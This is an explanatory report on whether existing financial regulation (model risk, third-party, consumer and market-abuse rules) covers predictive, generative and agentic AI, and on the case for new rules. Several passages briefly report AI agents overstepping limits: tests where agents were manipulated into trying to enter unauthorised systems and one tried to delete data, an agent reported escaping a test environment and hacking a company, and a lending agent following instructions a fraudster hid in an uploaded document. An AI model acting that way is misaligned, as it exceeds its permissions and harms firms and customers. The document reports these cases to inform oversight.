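# Gaps in financial regulation for new uses of AI, and the case for reusing existing rules

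## How financial regulation manages risk, and what counts as a gap

Financial regulation is the law and official supervision that govern banks, insurers, brokers, exchanges and other firms that handle money for the public. In *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, Paul sorts most of the rules since the 2008 crisis into three groups: rules that keep firms sound, rules that protect their customers, and rules that make firms comply with the law generally, across borders.

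Financial firms adopted AI early, to score loan applicants, catch fraud and trade. More recently they have added systems that write text and systems that take actions, and the rules mostly predate both. One response, the reuse position, is that existing financial rules should govern AI in finance, interpreted and supplemented by guidance where needed. It starts from an observation in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own: the risks AI poses in finance are largely ones authorities already watch, though AI may heighten some of them. Whether existing rules also cover those risks is a separate question, and the answer depends on which rules one means.

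### Four regimes

Banks use models to estimate things they cannot observe, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Model risk management is the routine for controlling model risk. The bank lists its models, then validates each one by examining its design and assumptions and comparing its estimates with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of loans would default and 5% did, someone has to explain why. The bank continues to monitor its models after launch. The routine also calls for "effective challenge", meaning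 criticism from people who have the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed.

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as a cyberattack. Because banks rent much of their technology, a large part of the regime covers how a bank chooses third-party suppliers, what its contracts allow it to inspect, and what happens if a supplier fails. In September 2026 the US agencies proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on third-party risk. The new deadline for comments is December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what their providers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster,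 *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

Consumer protection law governs how a firm treats its customers. In the United States, it bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race or sex, requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit, prohibits deceptive statements, and sets procedures for correcting mistaken electronic payments. Firms owe these duties to their customers, so a bank can break them even when it is financially sound.

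Market abuse law protects the fairness of trading. It prohibits insider dealing, which is trading on important information that the public does not have, and manipulation, which is creating a false impression of supply, demand or price. One form of manipulation is spoofing, where a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. Many of these offences depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply to software.

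### Statutes, rules and guidance

The four regimes differ in legal form. Legislatures pass statutes, and agencies use the powers those statutes give them to adopt binding rules, also called regulations. Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of good practice, which firms have no legal duty to follow. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, wrote this distinction into a rule (Federal Register, 2021). Its bank examiners may cite guidance as an example of prudent conduct, but they may not criticize a bank for "violating" it, and the agency will not bring an enforcement action on that basis.

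A dispute over data breaches shows the difference between a binding rule and a stated commitment. A codified rule requires banks to tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours. The regulators have said they will report their own breaches to banks within 72 hours, but Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that they said so in a memo nobody can enforce.

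If guidance cannot support a penalty, an examiner needs another basis, such as a violation of a statute or rule, or an "unsafe or unsound practice". Under US banking law, such a practice can justify an order to stop, a fine or, at the extreme, the loss of deposit insurance. For decades courts drew on a 1966 description of these practices, which covered imprudent conduct whose *possible* consequences included abnormal risk or loss. In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced this with a narrower definition. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the conduct must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be *likely* to materially harm it or to put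 the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss.

The same rule limits the "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that goes to a bank's board. Examiners may issue one if the bank has broken a banking-related law or if material financial harm "could reasonably be expected", a lower bar than "likely". Anything less serious becomes a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides what to do about it. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

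If a bank's untested chatbot gives customers wrong information about fees, the examiner cannot penalize the bank for ignoring guidance on testing. The sums are probably too small to harm the bank's financial condition, so the examiner has a case only if the wrong answers broke consumer law. A claim that "existing frameworks already cover" some use of AI is therefore much stronger when the framework is a statute or a rule. Guidance still has influence, since banks often ask for it and examiners use it to explain what they consider prudent. But two advocacy groups opposed the FDIC's 2021 rule, and one warned that it would signal to banks that they had wider discretion to ignore guidance.

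### Technology neutrality and the regulatory perimeter

Technology neutrality is the principle that rules apply to an activity and its effects, regardless of the tool used. For example, a lender may not discriminate, whether it uses a loan officer, a spreadsheet or a neural network to decide who gets a loan. The OECD's *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* describes the principle as broadly guiding financial regulation across the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

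The supervisory framework that the OCC (2026) gave its examiners in November applies the idea to risk. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, and a bank may rank its systems by the consequences of failure instead of by their sophistication. A simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. (The document's own term is "super intelligence", or SI, which US federal agencies have used for AI since an executive order of autumn 2026. It implies no particular level of ability.)

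Technology neutrality leaves open some questions about how financial rules apply to AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the framework as saying that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged, but that its complexity, opacity and speed may make it harder to tell how a requirement applies or to detect a breach. Some rules are also not technology-neutral. The EU AI Act attaches duties to certain AI systems as such, and the US model risk guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI by name.

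The regulatory perimeter separates the firms and activities a financial regulator may oversee from those it may not. A bank is inside the perimeter, but the company that trained the bank's language model is usually outside, even if hundreds of banks depend on it. BIS staff report that some jurisdictions have begun to oversee critical technology suppliers directly, but that the most common approach is still to make each financial firm manage the risk from its own suppliers.

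### Predictive, generative and agentic AI

Three kinds of AI matter here, and they differ in their output. Predictive machine learning finds patterns in past data and produces an estimate or a category, such as a default probability, a fraud alert or an insurance premium. Staff can later check the output against what happened, such as whether a borrower repaid. Generative AI produces text, code or other content. In a bank it might summarize a loan file, draft a report or answer a customer. Its output is harder to check, since a question can have many acceptable answers and a fluent answer may still be wrong. Agentic AI plans and takes actions with limited human direction, such as opening a case, requesting a document or making a payment. Staff must then check a whole sequence of steps, some of which may be hard to reverse.

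One product can combine all three. For example, a language model may request a conventional credit score and then act on the result. The routine for validating the score was not designed to test the language model or the actions it takes.

### Five kinds of gap

People who say that regulation has "gaps" for AI can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

| Kind of gap | What is missing | Example |
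|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The rule's wording leaves the AI system out. | A bank's language model falls outside the US model risk guidance because that guidance excludes generative AI. |
| Standard gap | The rule applies, but no one can carry out its test on the system, or the rule does not say what is adequate. | A firm must test an agent before using it, but, as the OECD page notes, it cannot test every path the agent may take. |
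| Perimeter gap | The party creating the risk is not regulated. | An AI developer changes a model that many banks rely on, and no financial regulator has power over the developer. |
| Liability gap | Harm occurs, but no one meets the legal conditions for responsibility. | A trading system learns to mislead other traders, and the offence requires an intent that no person had. |
| System-level gap | Every firm complies, yet the risk they create together is unaddressed. | Many funds use similar, well-tested models, which all sell the same assets on the same day. |

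An agency can close a scope gap by editing a definition, and may be able to close a standard gap with better guidance. A perimeter gap usually needs a legislature, because an agency cannot give itself authority over new firms. The case for reusing existing rules can therefore be right about one gap and wrong about another. System-level gaps are hard to close because supervisors mostly examine one firm at a time. When critics complained that the August 2026 rule neglected risks to the financial system, the agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that such concerns "are not the focus" of these powers, though they expected sounder individual banks to strengthen the system.

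The law has a gap if a diligent regulator, with enough staff and full information, could not act under the existing text. If the regulator could act, the problem is one of enforcement, caused by budgets, priorities or evidence, and new law may add little. Evidence is a constraint with AI because, as the OECD page reports, limited data on firms' adoption of AI makes it difficult to evaluate how they use it.

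Weak enforcement and a lack of legal authority can also overlap. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap the new limits on supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. Some of these limits have been binding on the OCC and the FDIC since the August rule took effect on November 2, so an examiner who wants to step in early may now lack the power to do so. The agencies defend the rule as a way to direct attention to the risks that cause banks to fail, and they cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Their opponents cite 2008, when, as one commenter put it, regulations could not keep up with rapid changes in banks' products.

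### A lender's agent, step by step

Suppose a US national bank uses an AI agent to handle personal loans and credit lines. The agent runs on a language model from an outside developer. It reads an applicant's documents, recommends a credit limit, answers questions and moves the funds.

The agent starts with a payslip and three months of bank statements. Privacy and data security law apply to the documents, and third-party risk management applies to the developer if the files pass through its servers. If the agent mistakes a one-off bonus for monthly salary, even thorough validation of the bank's credit model would miss the error if it took the income figure as given. The model risk guidance does not cover the agent's reading of the payslip, because that does not look like "modeling" and the tool is generative. The bank's general duty to operate prudently still applies. It is therefore uncertain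 how the rules apply even before anyone has made a credit decision.

The next step is setting the credit limit. If the agent passes the income figure to a conventional scoring model, the guidance covers that model. If the language model sets the limit itself, there is a scope gap. Consumer credit law applies in both cases, so the bank may not discriminate and must be able to give reasons for a refusal. There are still standard gaps, because it is doubtful whether the bank can prove that it complies. A language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its output, and the OECD page says that many struggle to set a fairness threshold and judge whether it is adequate.

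The bank might answer that a loan officer approves every recommendation. In the OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, "human-in-the-loop" generally means review and approval before anyone uses an output, while "human-on-the-loop" means active monitoring with the authority and practical ability to intervene. An officer who approves 300 recommendations a day formally meets the first definition but might not notice the misread bonus.

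The applicant then asks whether paying early will cost anything, and the agent wrongly says no. The law is fairly clear that the bank cannot easily deny responsibility for the answer, because it chose to speak to its customer through the agent. But the law does not set a tolerable error rate. An agent that gives one wrong answer in ten thousand might be more accurate than a call center, but that answer still misinforms the customer who relies on it.

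Last, the agent pays out the loan and later collects repayments. Payment law, money-laundering checks and cybersecurity duties all apply. If the agent sends the loan to the wrong account, the bank has lost its own money and has a strong reason to fix the problem. If it takes a repayment twice from the customer's account at another bank, the customer can dispute the error with that other bank under the procedures for electronic transfers. Responsibility is less clear if a fraudster hid instructions in an uploaded document and the agent followed them. The lending bank will probably bear the loss at first and then seek compensation from the developer, and what it recovers will depend largely on their contract. The OCC has no general power over the developer's other business, so a perimeter gap remains even where the customer is fully protected.

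Market abuse law has little relevance when the applicant is a household. It would matter if a listed company applied and the agent read its unpublished results, because the bank would then have to keep that information from its traders and from any trading system that shared the agent's memory.

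## The case for reusing existing frameworks

The reuse position rests on four claims:

1. AI mostly enlarges risks that regulators already know, and seldom creates new ones.
2. Firms' duties attach to what they do and to the results, so the duties survive a change of tool.
3. Where a duty is hard to apply to AI, regulators can settle the question through interpretation and guidance.
4. Rules written specially for AI would duplicate existing ones, depend on disputed definitions and soon go out of date.

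One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might agree, for instance, that the risks are familiar but think guidance is too weak to control them. The claim about guidance matters most, because even officials who favor reuse concede that existing rules leave questions about AI unanswered.

### Familiar risks, made larger

The main evidence that the risks are familiar comes from a BIS paper published in December 2024, FSI Insights No 63. Three BIS staff members and an official of the Philippine central bank wrote it, and the views are their own. The paper focuses on banks and insurers, with particular attention to newer guidance from seven jurisdictions (Brazil, China, the European Union, Qatar, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States), several of which have more than one authority.

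The authors collected the risks that earlier official reports had attributed to AI and sorted them by type. Nearly all of them fit categories that supervisors already used. If an insurer's model learned from data that predate a new disease, the insurer may charge too little, which is ordinary insurance risk. If an outsider copies a model by querying it repeatedly, that is cyber risk. If many firms behave alike because they use similar models and data, that is herding, which worried central banks long before AI. The authors concluded that AI may worsen existing risks, especially model risk and risks to data, but does not currently appear to add new ones.

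The official BIS summary of the paper makes two exceptions, both for generative AI: hallucination, where a model produces false or inappropriate output, and anthropomorphism, where people treat a model as if it had human qualities and so trust it too much. The paper itself is less definite about hallucination. Its tables list hallucination under model risk, with other kinds of inaccurate output, and its text calls only the anthropomorphism risks unique.

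If hallucination is just another model error, a bank can control it by measuring how often it happens and setting a tolerance, as it would for a credit score. That is difficult when the same question can produce different answers on different days. Anthropomorphism is different because the person reading the output makes the mistake. Staff could believe a model too readily even if the bank had validated it perfectly.

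A more general problem with the sorting exercise is that naming a risk does not provide a control for it. Almost any AI failure, for example, would count as operational risk. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters, published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The FSB wrote that not all AI risks are new but that some newer ones are specific to technologies such as agentic AI.

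The final version, published on October 15, describes a large life insurer's tests of its AI agents. The insurer found that people could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Policymakers also had in mind a case from outside finance. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

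Supporters of reuse can answer that banks have always had to keep people out of systems they should not touch. The usual controls are narrow permissions, activity logs and a second approver for large payments, and these can restrain an agent whatever the reason for its behavior. But banks also rely on their staff's common sense. A clerk told to clear a backlog of complaints will not normally delete them. The FSB's earlier guidance recommended treating AI as "synthetic employees", but the final version dropped the idea. The FSB now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reports.

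The claim that AI risks are familiar is well supported for predictive models but much less so for agents. The BIS paper dates from a time when banks and insurers made little use of generative AI with customers, and it mentions agents only in passing.

### Duties that follow the activity

The BIS paper also compares general AI guidance, which applies to every industry, with what financial regulation already requires, and finds that the themes largely match. It describes cases where AI makes those existing requirements harder to meet.

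| Theme of AI guidance | Existing financial duty | Where AI strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Test models independently and monitor them | Generative AI can give different results from the same input |
| Accountability | The board and senior managers answer for the firm's activities, including outsourced ones | Automating a decision conflicts with having a person intervene in it |
| Transparency | Document models, and tell customers the main reasons for a refusal | More complex models often perform better but are harder to explain |
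| Fairness | Treat customers fairly and do not discriminate | Bias can arise without any intent and is hard to measure |
| Security | Protect data and keep services running | The firm may not see its supplier's controls |

A bank's duties when it outsources a model are the same whether or not the model uses AI. A bank that buys an AI credit model has to validate it to the same standard as a model it built. Supervisors expect the contract to require the supplier to provide test results, evidence that the model suits the bank's purpose and a description of its limits. The international association of insurance supervisors similarly reviewed its own core principles and judged them broad enough to cover AI risks.

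There is some evidence that these duties affect what firms do. According to the BIS paper, firms are cautious about using generative AI with customers partly because existing requirements set a high bar, such as the need to validate a model's results. Some firms banned generative AI while they worked out how to control it. If so, existing rules limited the use of a new tool without any AI law.

But unclear rules may also explain part of this caution. BIS staff report that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, found that some banks held back because they were unsure what regulators expected. Uncertainty is a poor way to control risk because it is likely to deter careful banks more than careless ones.

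A harder objection is that many financial duties depend on the type of firm, whatever the principle of technology neutrality implies. Non-bank lenders are often more established users of AI than banks, and often come under different rules. The BIS paper also describes "banking-as-a-service", in which a technology company deals with the customer while a bank behind it makes the credit decision. If the bank's model came from a third company, it is unclear who should explain a refusal to the applicant, and each firm may leave it to the others even if all agree that an explanation is owed.

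Technology suppliers have proposed dividing responsibility as in cloud computing, where the supplier and the customer each take responsibility for what they control. The developer would document the underlying model, and the bank would answer for how it adapts and uses it. The BIS paper suggests that this could be enough for reliability, since a bank can monitor the results of its own use, but expresses doubt that it is enough for explanations. When the underlying model largely determines a decision, the bank may be unable to explain it adequately. If developers had to explain their part to customers, financial authorities would need to identify and oversee those developers, which would go beyond existing frameworks in most countries.

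Some firms would prefer regulators to focus more on the controls around an AI system, or the fairness of its decisions, than on how it reached them. This approach is consistent with regulating outcomes. But where the law already gives customers a right to know the reasons for a decision, the approach would mean relaxing an existing duty, and the case for reusing existing rules depends on keeping such duties.

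### What guidance can settle

The BIS paper says that AI may require "clarifications, revisions or even new regulations", which goes further than simply reusing existing rules. It lists six areas for attention.

Four of the gaps concern how firms manage AI. Regulators may need to specify who is responsible at each stage of a system's life and when a person must intervene. They may also need to specify what expertise they expect from boards and staff, what makes a technique for explaining a model good enough, and how firms should manage data. Most of these are standard gaps, which guidance can often close.

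The other two areas are gaps in the regulatory perimeter, the set of firms the rules cover, and guidance cannot close them. One is new kinds of lenders and layered arrangements such as banking-as-a-service. The other is the small group of large technology companies that supply cloud and AI services to many firms at once. The authors say this concentration strengthens the case for overseeing such suppliers directly, where authorities have the legal power.

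Reusing existing rules is harder for regulators that lack suitable ones, which complicates the case for reuse in model risk. Some countries have model risk rules for all of a bank's models. Others have them only for the models banks use to calculate regulatory capital, the cushion they must hold against losses, and others have only general rules on risk. The advice for the last two groups is to consider new model risk regulations covering every type of model, including AI.

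The best argument for guidance is that regulators can write and correct it quickly. The FSB took about four months to turn its draft into a final version with stronger recommendations on agents. The EU AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and generative AI became a mass product in the meantime.

Guidance does not bind anyone, and US examiners now have less room to press a bank that ignores it, so a bank that finds it inconvenient may take the risk. But guidance can still matter if it helps decide whether someone has met a binding duty. For example, a statute may require reasonable care, and a regulator may then publish examples of what reasonable care with AI looks like. A firm that ignored those examples would have to explain how it had still taken reasonable care.

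### Making a named manager answerable

One version of this idea puts the binding duty on individual managers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance: Putting the Human in the Loop* (Buckley, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, 2021) argues that traditional regulation would struggle with opaque AI systems even if regulators had unlimited resources and expertise. The paper argues that it would be more effective to strengthen governance inside the firm, using the manager-responsibility regimes that several countries adopted after the 2008 financial crisis.

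Britain's regime for holding senior managers accountable, for example, began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had found it hard to punish senior bankers because committees had shared responsibility for the decisions that failed, and no individual was clearly accountable. Now people in the most senior roles need the regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator knows in advance who is accountable for what.

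If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can also act against the manager. It has to show that the breach happened in the manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The penalties include fines and bans. Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore have their own versions, but the United States has no general equivalent.

Suppose that the lender's agent described earlier worked for a British bank and told customers that early repayment was free when it was not. If those answers broke a consumer rule, the regulator would look up which senior manager was responsible for that part of the business. It might ask whether the manager had someone test the agent on questions about fees, whether anyone read a sample of its conversations, and how long the bank took to correct the error after the first complaints. The proposal is attractive because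 the regulator could examine human decisions that leave evidence, without needing to know why an opaque language model gave the wrong answer.

Buckley and colleagues use "in the loop" in an unusual sense, to mean mainly that a person is legally responsible for the system, not that someone approves each output. A manager with that responsibility might decide that approving 300 loans a day is pointless and pay for better testing instead.

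The word "reasonably" is the weak point, because it is hard for a regulator to prove that a manager did too little when nobody agrees on how much testing an agent needs. The gap in standards remains, but it now affects the manager's duty instead of the firm's. A cautious regulator may rarely bring such cases, while a harsh one might hold managers responsible for faults in a supplier's model that they could not have found.

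The paper addresses part of this by proposing to tailor manager responsibility to AI and, in some cases, to add independent AI review committees so that a manager doesn't judge the technology alone. The committees would help, since their advice would also be a record of what the manager knew. But the proposal adapts existing manager responsibility regimes, so a country without one would first have to legislate.

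### The trouble with rules written for AI

One argument against special rules for AI is that AI is hard to define. No definition for financial regulation is accepted worldwide, though authorities are moving toward the OECD's, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A definition this broad may also cover basic statistical models that banks have used for decades. A narrower definition could list particular techniques, but developers might stop using them, and a BIS paper notes that "It is hard to regulate something that is in flux."

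The second complaint is that new AI rules duplicate existing ones. The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate a person's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Providers of these systems need risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. A large European bank already has departments for most of these, but it may have to show separately that its AI systems comply with the Act. According to the BIS paper, the EU's banking and insurance authorities might have to issue their own rules to clarify how the Act applies.

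Extra procedures can also delay tools that protect people. HSBC estimates that its AI system for detecting money laundering finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as the system it replaced, with 60% fewer alerts. The FSB notes that firms that do not adopt AI may be less able to manage risks such as fraud. A rule that treated all AI as dangerous would hinder efforts to manage these risks, even if it prevented harm elsewhere.

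However, existing frameworks also contain definitions, which can go out of date too. For example, a bank has to decide what counts as "generative" or "agentic" before it can apply the exclusion in the US model risk guidance. AI rules also do not have to cover every use of AI. Most vary with risk, and a regulator can exempt harmless uses such as summarizing the minutes of internal meetings.

Among the authorities examined in the BIS paper, only the Qatar Central Bank and several US state insurance regulators had written AI rules without waiting for agreement on a definition. In Qatar, the person overseeing a high-risk system must have the authority and the tools to interrupt it, for example with a stop button. Under New York's guidance, insurers should not use AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that it does not discriminate unfairly. This goes further than a general ban on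 discrimination because the insurer has to produce the evidence itself.

Defenders of reuse can reply that these are narrow measures by specialist regulators, who can revise them more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. That is fair. The risk of early obsolescence is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a broad AI statute, but a much weaker reason to oppose a short rule from a financial regulator about one identifiable problem. Cloud computing is a precedent. Some authorities issued specific rules for its heightened security risks, while general rules on technology and outsourcing continued to cover most of its use.

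The complaint about duplication may also come too late in some places. Brazil, China, the EU and Qatar were among the jurisdictions that had passed or were preparing AI legislation, according to the BIS paper. Financial supervisors there may have to enforce parts of those laws whatever they think of them. They would then have to work out how to fit the new duties into existing supervision, so that a bank can use the same tests and records for both.

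### With or without AI-specific guidance

Reuse can mean either of two policies. Under strict reuse, regulators leave the existing texts unchanged and apply them to AI case by case, and courts settle disputes. Under the second, the existing duties remain the source of legal obligation, but regulators publish guidance on what those duties mean for AI. The OCC's framework for bank examiners is a U.S. example. Such guidance still counts as reuse if withdrawing it would leave firms' legal duties the same.

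Strict reuse avoids the need to define AI, but every bank and examiner has to work out the same problems separately. A large bank can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, while a small one may copy its competitors or do without the tool. Most of the 49 jurisdictions in an early 2024 OECD survey did not plan new regulations on AI in finance, according to BIS staff. They did not necessarily favor strict reuse, since guidance would not count as regulation in most of them.

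The FSB's 12 sound practices are the leading international example of reusing existing rules with added guidance. The first four cover running the firm as a whole, and the other eight cover managing each use of AI from design to retirement.

| Practice | What it asks of the firm |
|---|---|
| Strategic direction and oversight | Keep AI adoption in line with the firm's strategy and its appetite for risk |
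| Governance and accountability | Make clear who is responsible for what |
| AI risk management | Add AI risks to the existing risk framework and record where the firm uses AI |
| Organizational adaptability | Update skills and controls as the technology changes |
| Risk assessment | Judge how important and how risky each use is, before launch and afterwards |
| Technology selection | Choose a system that suits the purpose and the risk |
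| Data governance | Keep the data for training, testing and use accurate, complete and secure |
| Explainability and transparency | Prefer explainable AI where appropriate, and add other controls where it is not feasible |
| Performance management | Test and monitor in proportion to the risk |
| Human oversight | Match supervision to the system's risk, complexity and autonomy |
| Cyber and technology security | Include AI threats in security tests and share information about them |
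| Third-party risk management | Manage dependence on suppliers, including what happens if one fails |

Most of these would still make sense if "AI" were replaced by "software" or "model", which supports the idea that managing AI well is largely ordinary good management. The main exceptions are explainability and human oversight. For example, a conventional payment program does not need a rule about how much it may do on its own.

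The FSB calls the practices a menu. Firms should apply them in proportion to their size and complexity and to the importance of the task, so a small insurer using AI to sort its mail can ignore much of the list. The practices are not an international standard, and firms that follow them must still comply with local law, but the FSB "strongly" encourages boards and senior managers to refer to them. According to a law firm's summary for clients, Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the practices are likely to influence how supervisors behave. For example, an examiner may well ask a bank why it skipped an item on the list.

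DIGIT reports that the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers after the consultation. The most concrete change is that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The lender's agent might answer questions about branch opening hours on its own but need approval to pay out more than a certain sum or to change the account that receives the money. Banks have long required a second signature on large payments, so the change specifies where an existing control should apply in a new system. A bank with only the general duty to operate prudently might have set the same triggers, or none.

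The practices have limits. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB said when it published the draft that it had not developed them to address the risks of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, though some would help firms respond. Yet in a press release from the FSB (2026), Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, who led the work, cited recent developments in frontier models as a sign of how fast AI changes. The practices also address firms one at a time. A bank's sensible plan for replacing its AI supplier may still fail if every other bank intends to switch to the same alternative.

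### China: guidance first, rules later

The most developed recent academic proposal treats reuse as a stage in developing AI rules. Lin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in China's Banking Sector*, argues that regulators should start with non-binding, high-level principles, then turn them into practical methods through pilot programs, handbooks and guidelines, and only then write binding law, such as a regulation on AI risk management. Lin argues that throughout this process the framework should be technology-neutral, vary with the risk of each use and be part of the existing risk regimes.

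Lin, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, defends this sequence because regulators do not yet know which risks will turn out to be serious and would learn from pilots what a binding rule should contain. The approach suits China's policy, which she describes as "develop first", in contrast to a European policy of regulating first. Chinese banks had 467.3 trillion yuan in assets by mid-2025, and the country's financial institutions increased their spending on information technology from about 360 billion yuan in 2023 to 395 billion in 2024. When a sector of that size is adopting AI quickly, a badly designed rule could do a lot of damage, and so could a long period without any rule. Lin warns that widespread use of similar algorithms could concentrate risk and amplify market swings.

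Her proposal supports the claim that guidance should come before law, but not that guidance is enough, since its last step is a binding rule about AI. That step is in some tension with technology neutrality, because a regulation on AI risk management would apply to a bank's AI but not to its spreadsheets. Making the rule strict only where AI causes a particular problem could resolve the tension, but the policy would then no longer rely only on existing rules.

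Lin's evidence also has a gap. She interviewed regulators, bankers, lawyers and entrepreneurs, but the regulators were officials of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and the Chinese bankers worked in Singapore. Where she could not get interviews, she used speeches and other public statements. These sources are better evidence of what officials intend than of how a bank in China responds to non-binding guidance. State-owned banks dominate the Chinese system, and they probably treat a regulator's suggestion more like an instruction than an American bank would. The first stage of her plan might therefore work better in China than in a country where banks can safely ignore guidance.

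### Who stands to gain from reuse

Several groups in the debate have a financial interest in reuse. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) represents large banks and other capital markets firms, which would bear the cost of stricter rules. It praised the FSB's leadership in its response to the FSB's draft (GFMA, 2026). The FSB (2026) also lists responses from the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, among others. Responding to a consultation does not imply endorsement, but these groups have a similar stake in the outcome.

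Technology suppliers also have an interest in reusing existing frameworks. Their proposal to divide responsibility with banks would require them to provide some documentation of their models, but a financial regulator with direct power over them could demand much more. Law firms that recommend comparing a bank's controls with the FSB's list also sell advice on making that comparison.

Another reason large banks may favor existing frameworks is that they have already paid to comply with them. A bank with hundreds of people in risk management can extend its procedures to AI fairly cheaply, while a new competitor has to build them from scratch. Regulators also have an interest in reuse, because it keeps decisions about AI in finance with the agencies that now supervise banks and insurers. A general AI law might give some of those decisions to a new authority.

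None of this makes the arguments wrong. The BIS authors and Lin have no comparable commercial stake, and they still think AI supervision should build on existing risk regimes. Beyond that, the BIS authors are open to new regulations and direct oversight of suppliers, while Lin expects binding AI rules eventually.

Reusing existing frameworks does not have to mean light regulation. Technology neutrality describes what a rule covers, while prescriptiveness describes how detailed it is. The ban on discrimination in lending, for example, is technology-neutral and very strict. A regulator could accept the case for neutrality and still require every lender to test its decisions for discrimination each quarter.

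## The case for new rules and powers

Critics of reuse accept that many of AI's risks are familiar, but argue that the usual tools of regulation don't work well on AI. Regulators read documents, test systems at intervals, register people and punish misconduct afterwards. These methods work best when a system stays the same between tests and a person makes the decisions.

In *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets* (2022), Fletcher, a law professor at Duke University, and Le, a practicing lawyer, make this argument one tool at a time. By "AI accountability" they mean holding the people and firms behind a system responsible for it, since an algorithm is not a legal person. They trace most of the difficulty to two features of AI. First, it is opaque, so even its programmers may not know how a model reached its output. Second, it depends on data, so a model that learned from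 calm markets, for example, may badly misjudge a crisis.

### Where four traditional tools fall short

To keep firms sound, prudential regulators can examine a model's source code or its performance. According to Fletcher and Le, code is so hard to read that even simple mistakes can escape notice, and reading it doesn't show how the model will behave once it interacts with other market participants. In 2011, the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, telling banks to test models' performance over a range of inputs. Fletcher and Le argue that machine learning has made much of that guidance obsolete, "effectively leaving AI unregulated from a prudential standpoint."

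That was an overstatement in 2022, because examiners still expected banks to validate machine-learning credit models, and the general duty to operate soundly covered everything else. But the concern is more justified now, because the agencies' 2026 guidance, which replaced the 2011 text, leaves out generative and agentic AI.

Registration gives regulators a list of who is in the market. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that polices US brokers under government oversight, also applies it to people who build trading algorithms. Anyone primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying one, or for supervising it day to day, must register as a securities trader and pass an exam. Fletcher and Le call this part of the framework reasonable. But the exam tests what people know about securities rules and doesn't make them answerable for everything the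 algorithm does.

Supervision of algorithmic trading relies heavily on broad principles. In December 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, told exchanges to have rules against market disruptions, maintain risk controls and report significant disruptions. Such principles can still apply when technology changes, but Fletcher and Le warn that they can be too vague to regulate anything. One CFTC commissioner dissented, partly because the principles mostly restated what exchanges already did. Fletcher and Le also distrust supervision by industry bodies, whose members have an interest in lenient rules. In 2016 a Democratic and a Republican senator jointly complained that one such body, FINRA, had failed to curb repeated misconduct by its members.

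Regulators have brought enforcement cases over some faulty algorithms. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged three related investment advisers with fraud. An error had disabled one of the risk controls in their investment model and cost investors $217 million. The advisers hid the error and then fixed it in secret. In 2018 the SEC charged Wealthfront, an automated adviser, with making false statements about a tax-saving strategy. Wealthfront's software had failed to flag trades that could undo the tax benefit in 31% of the accounts using the strategy.

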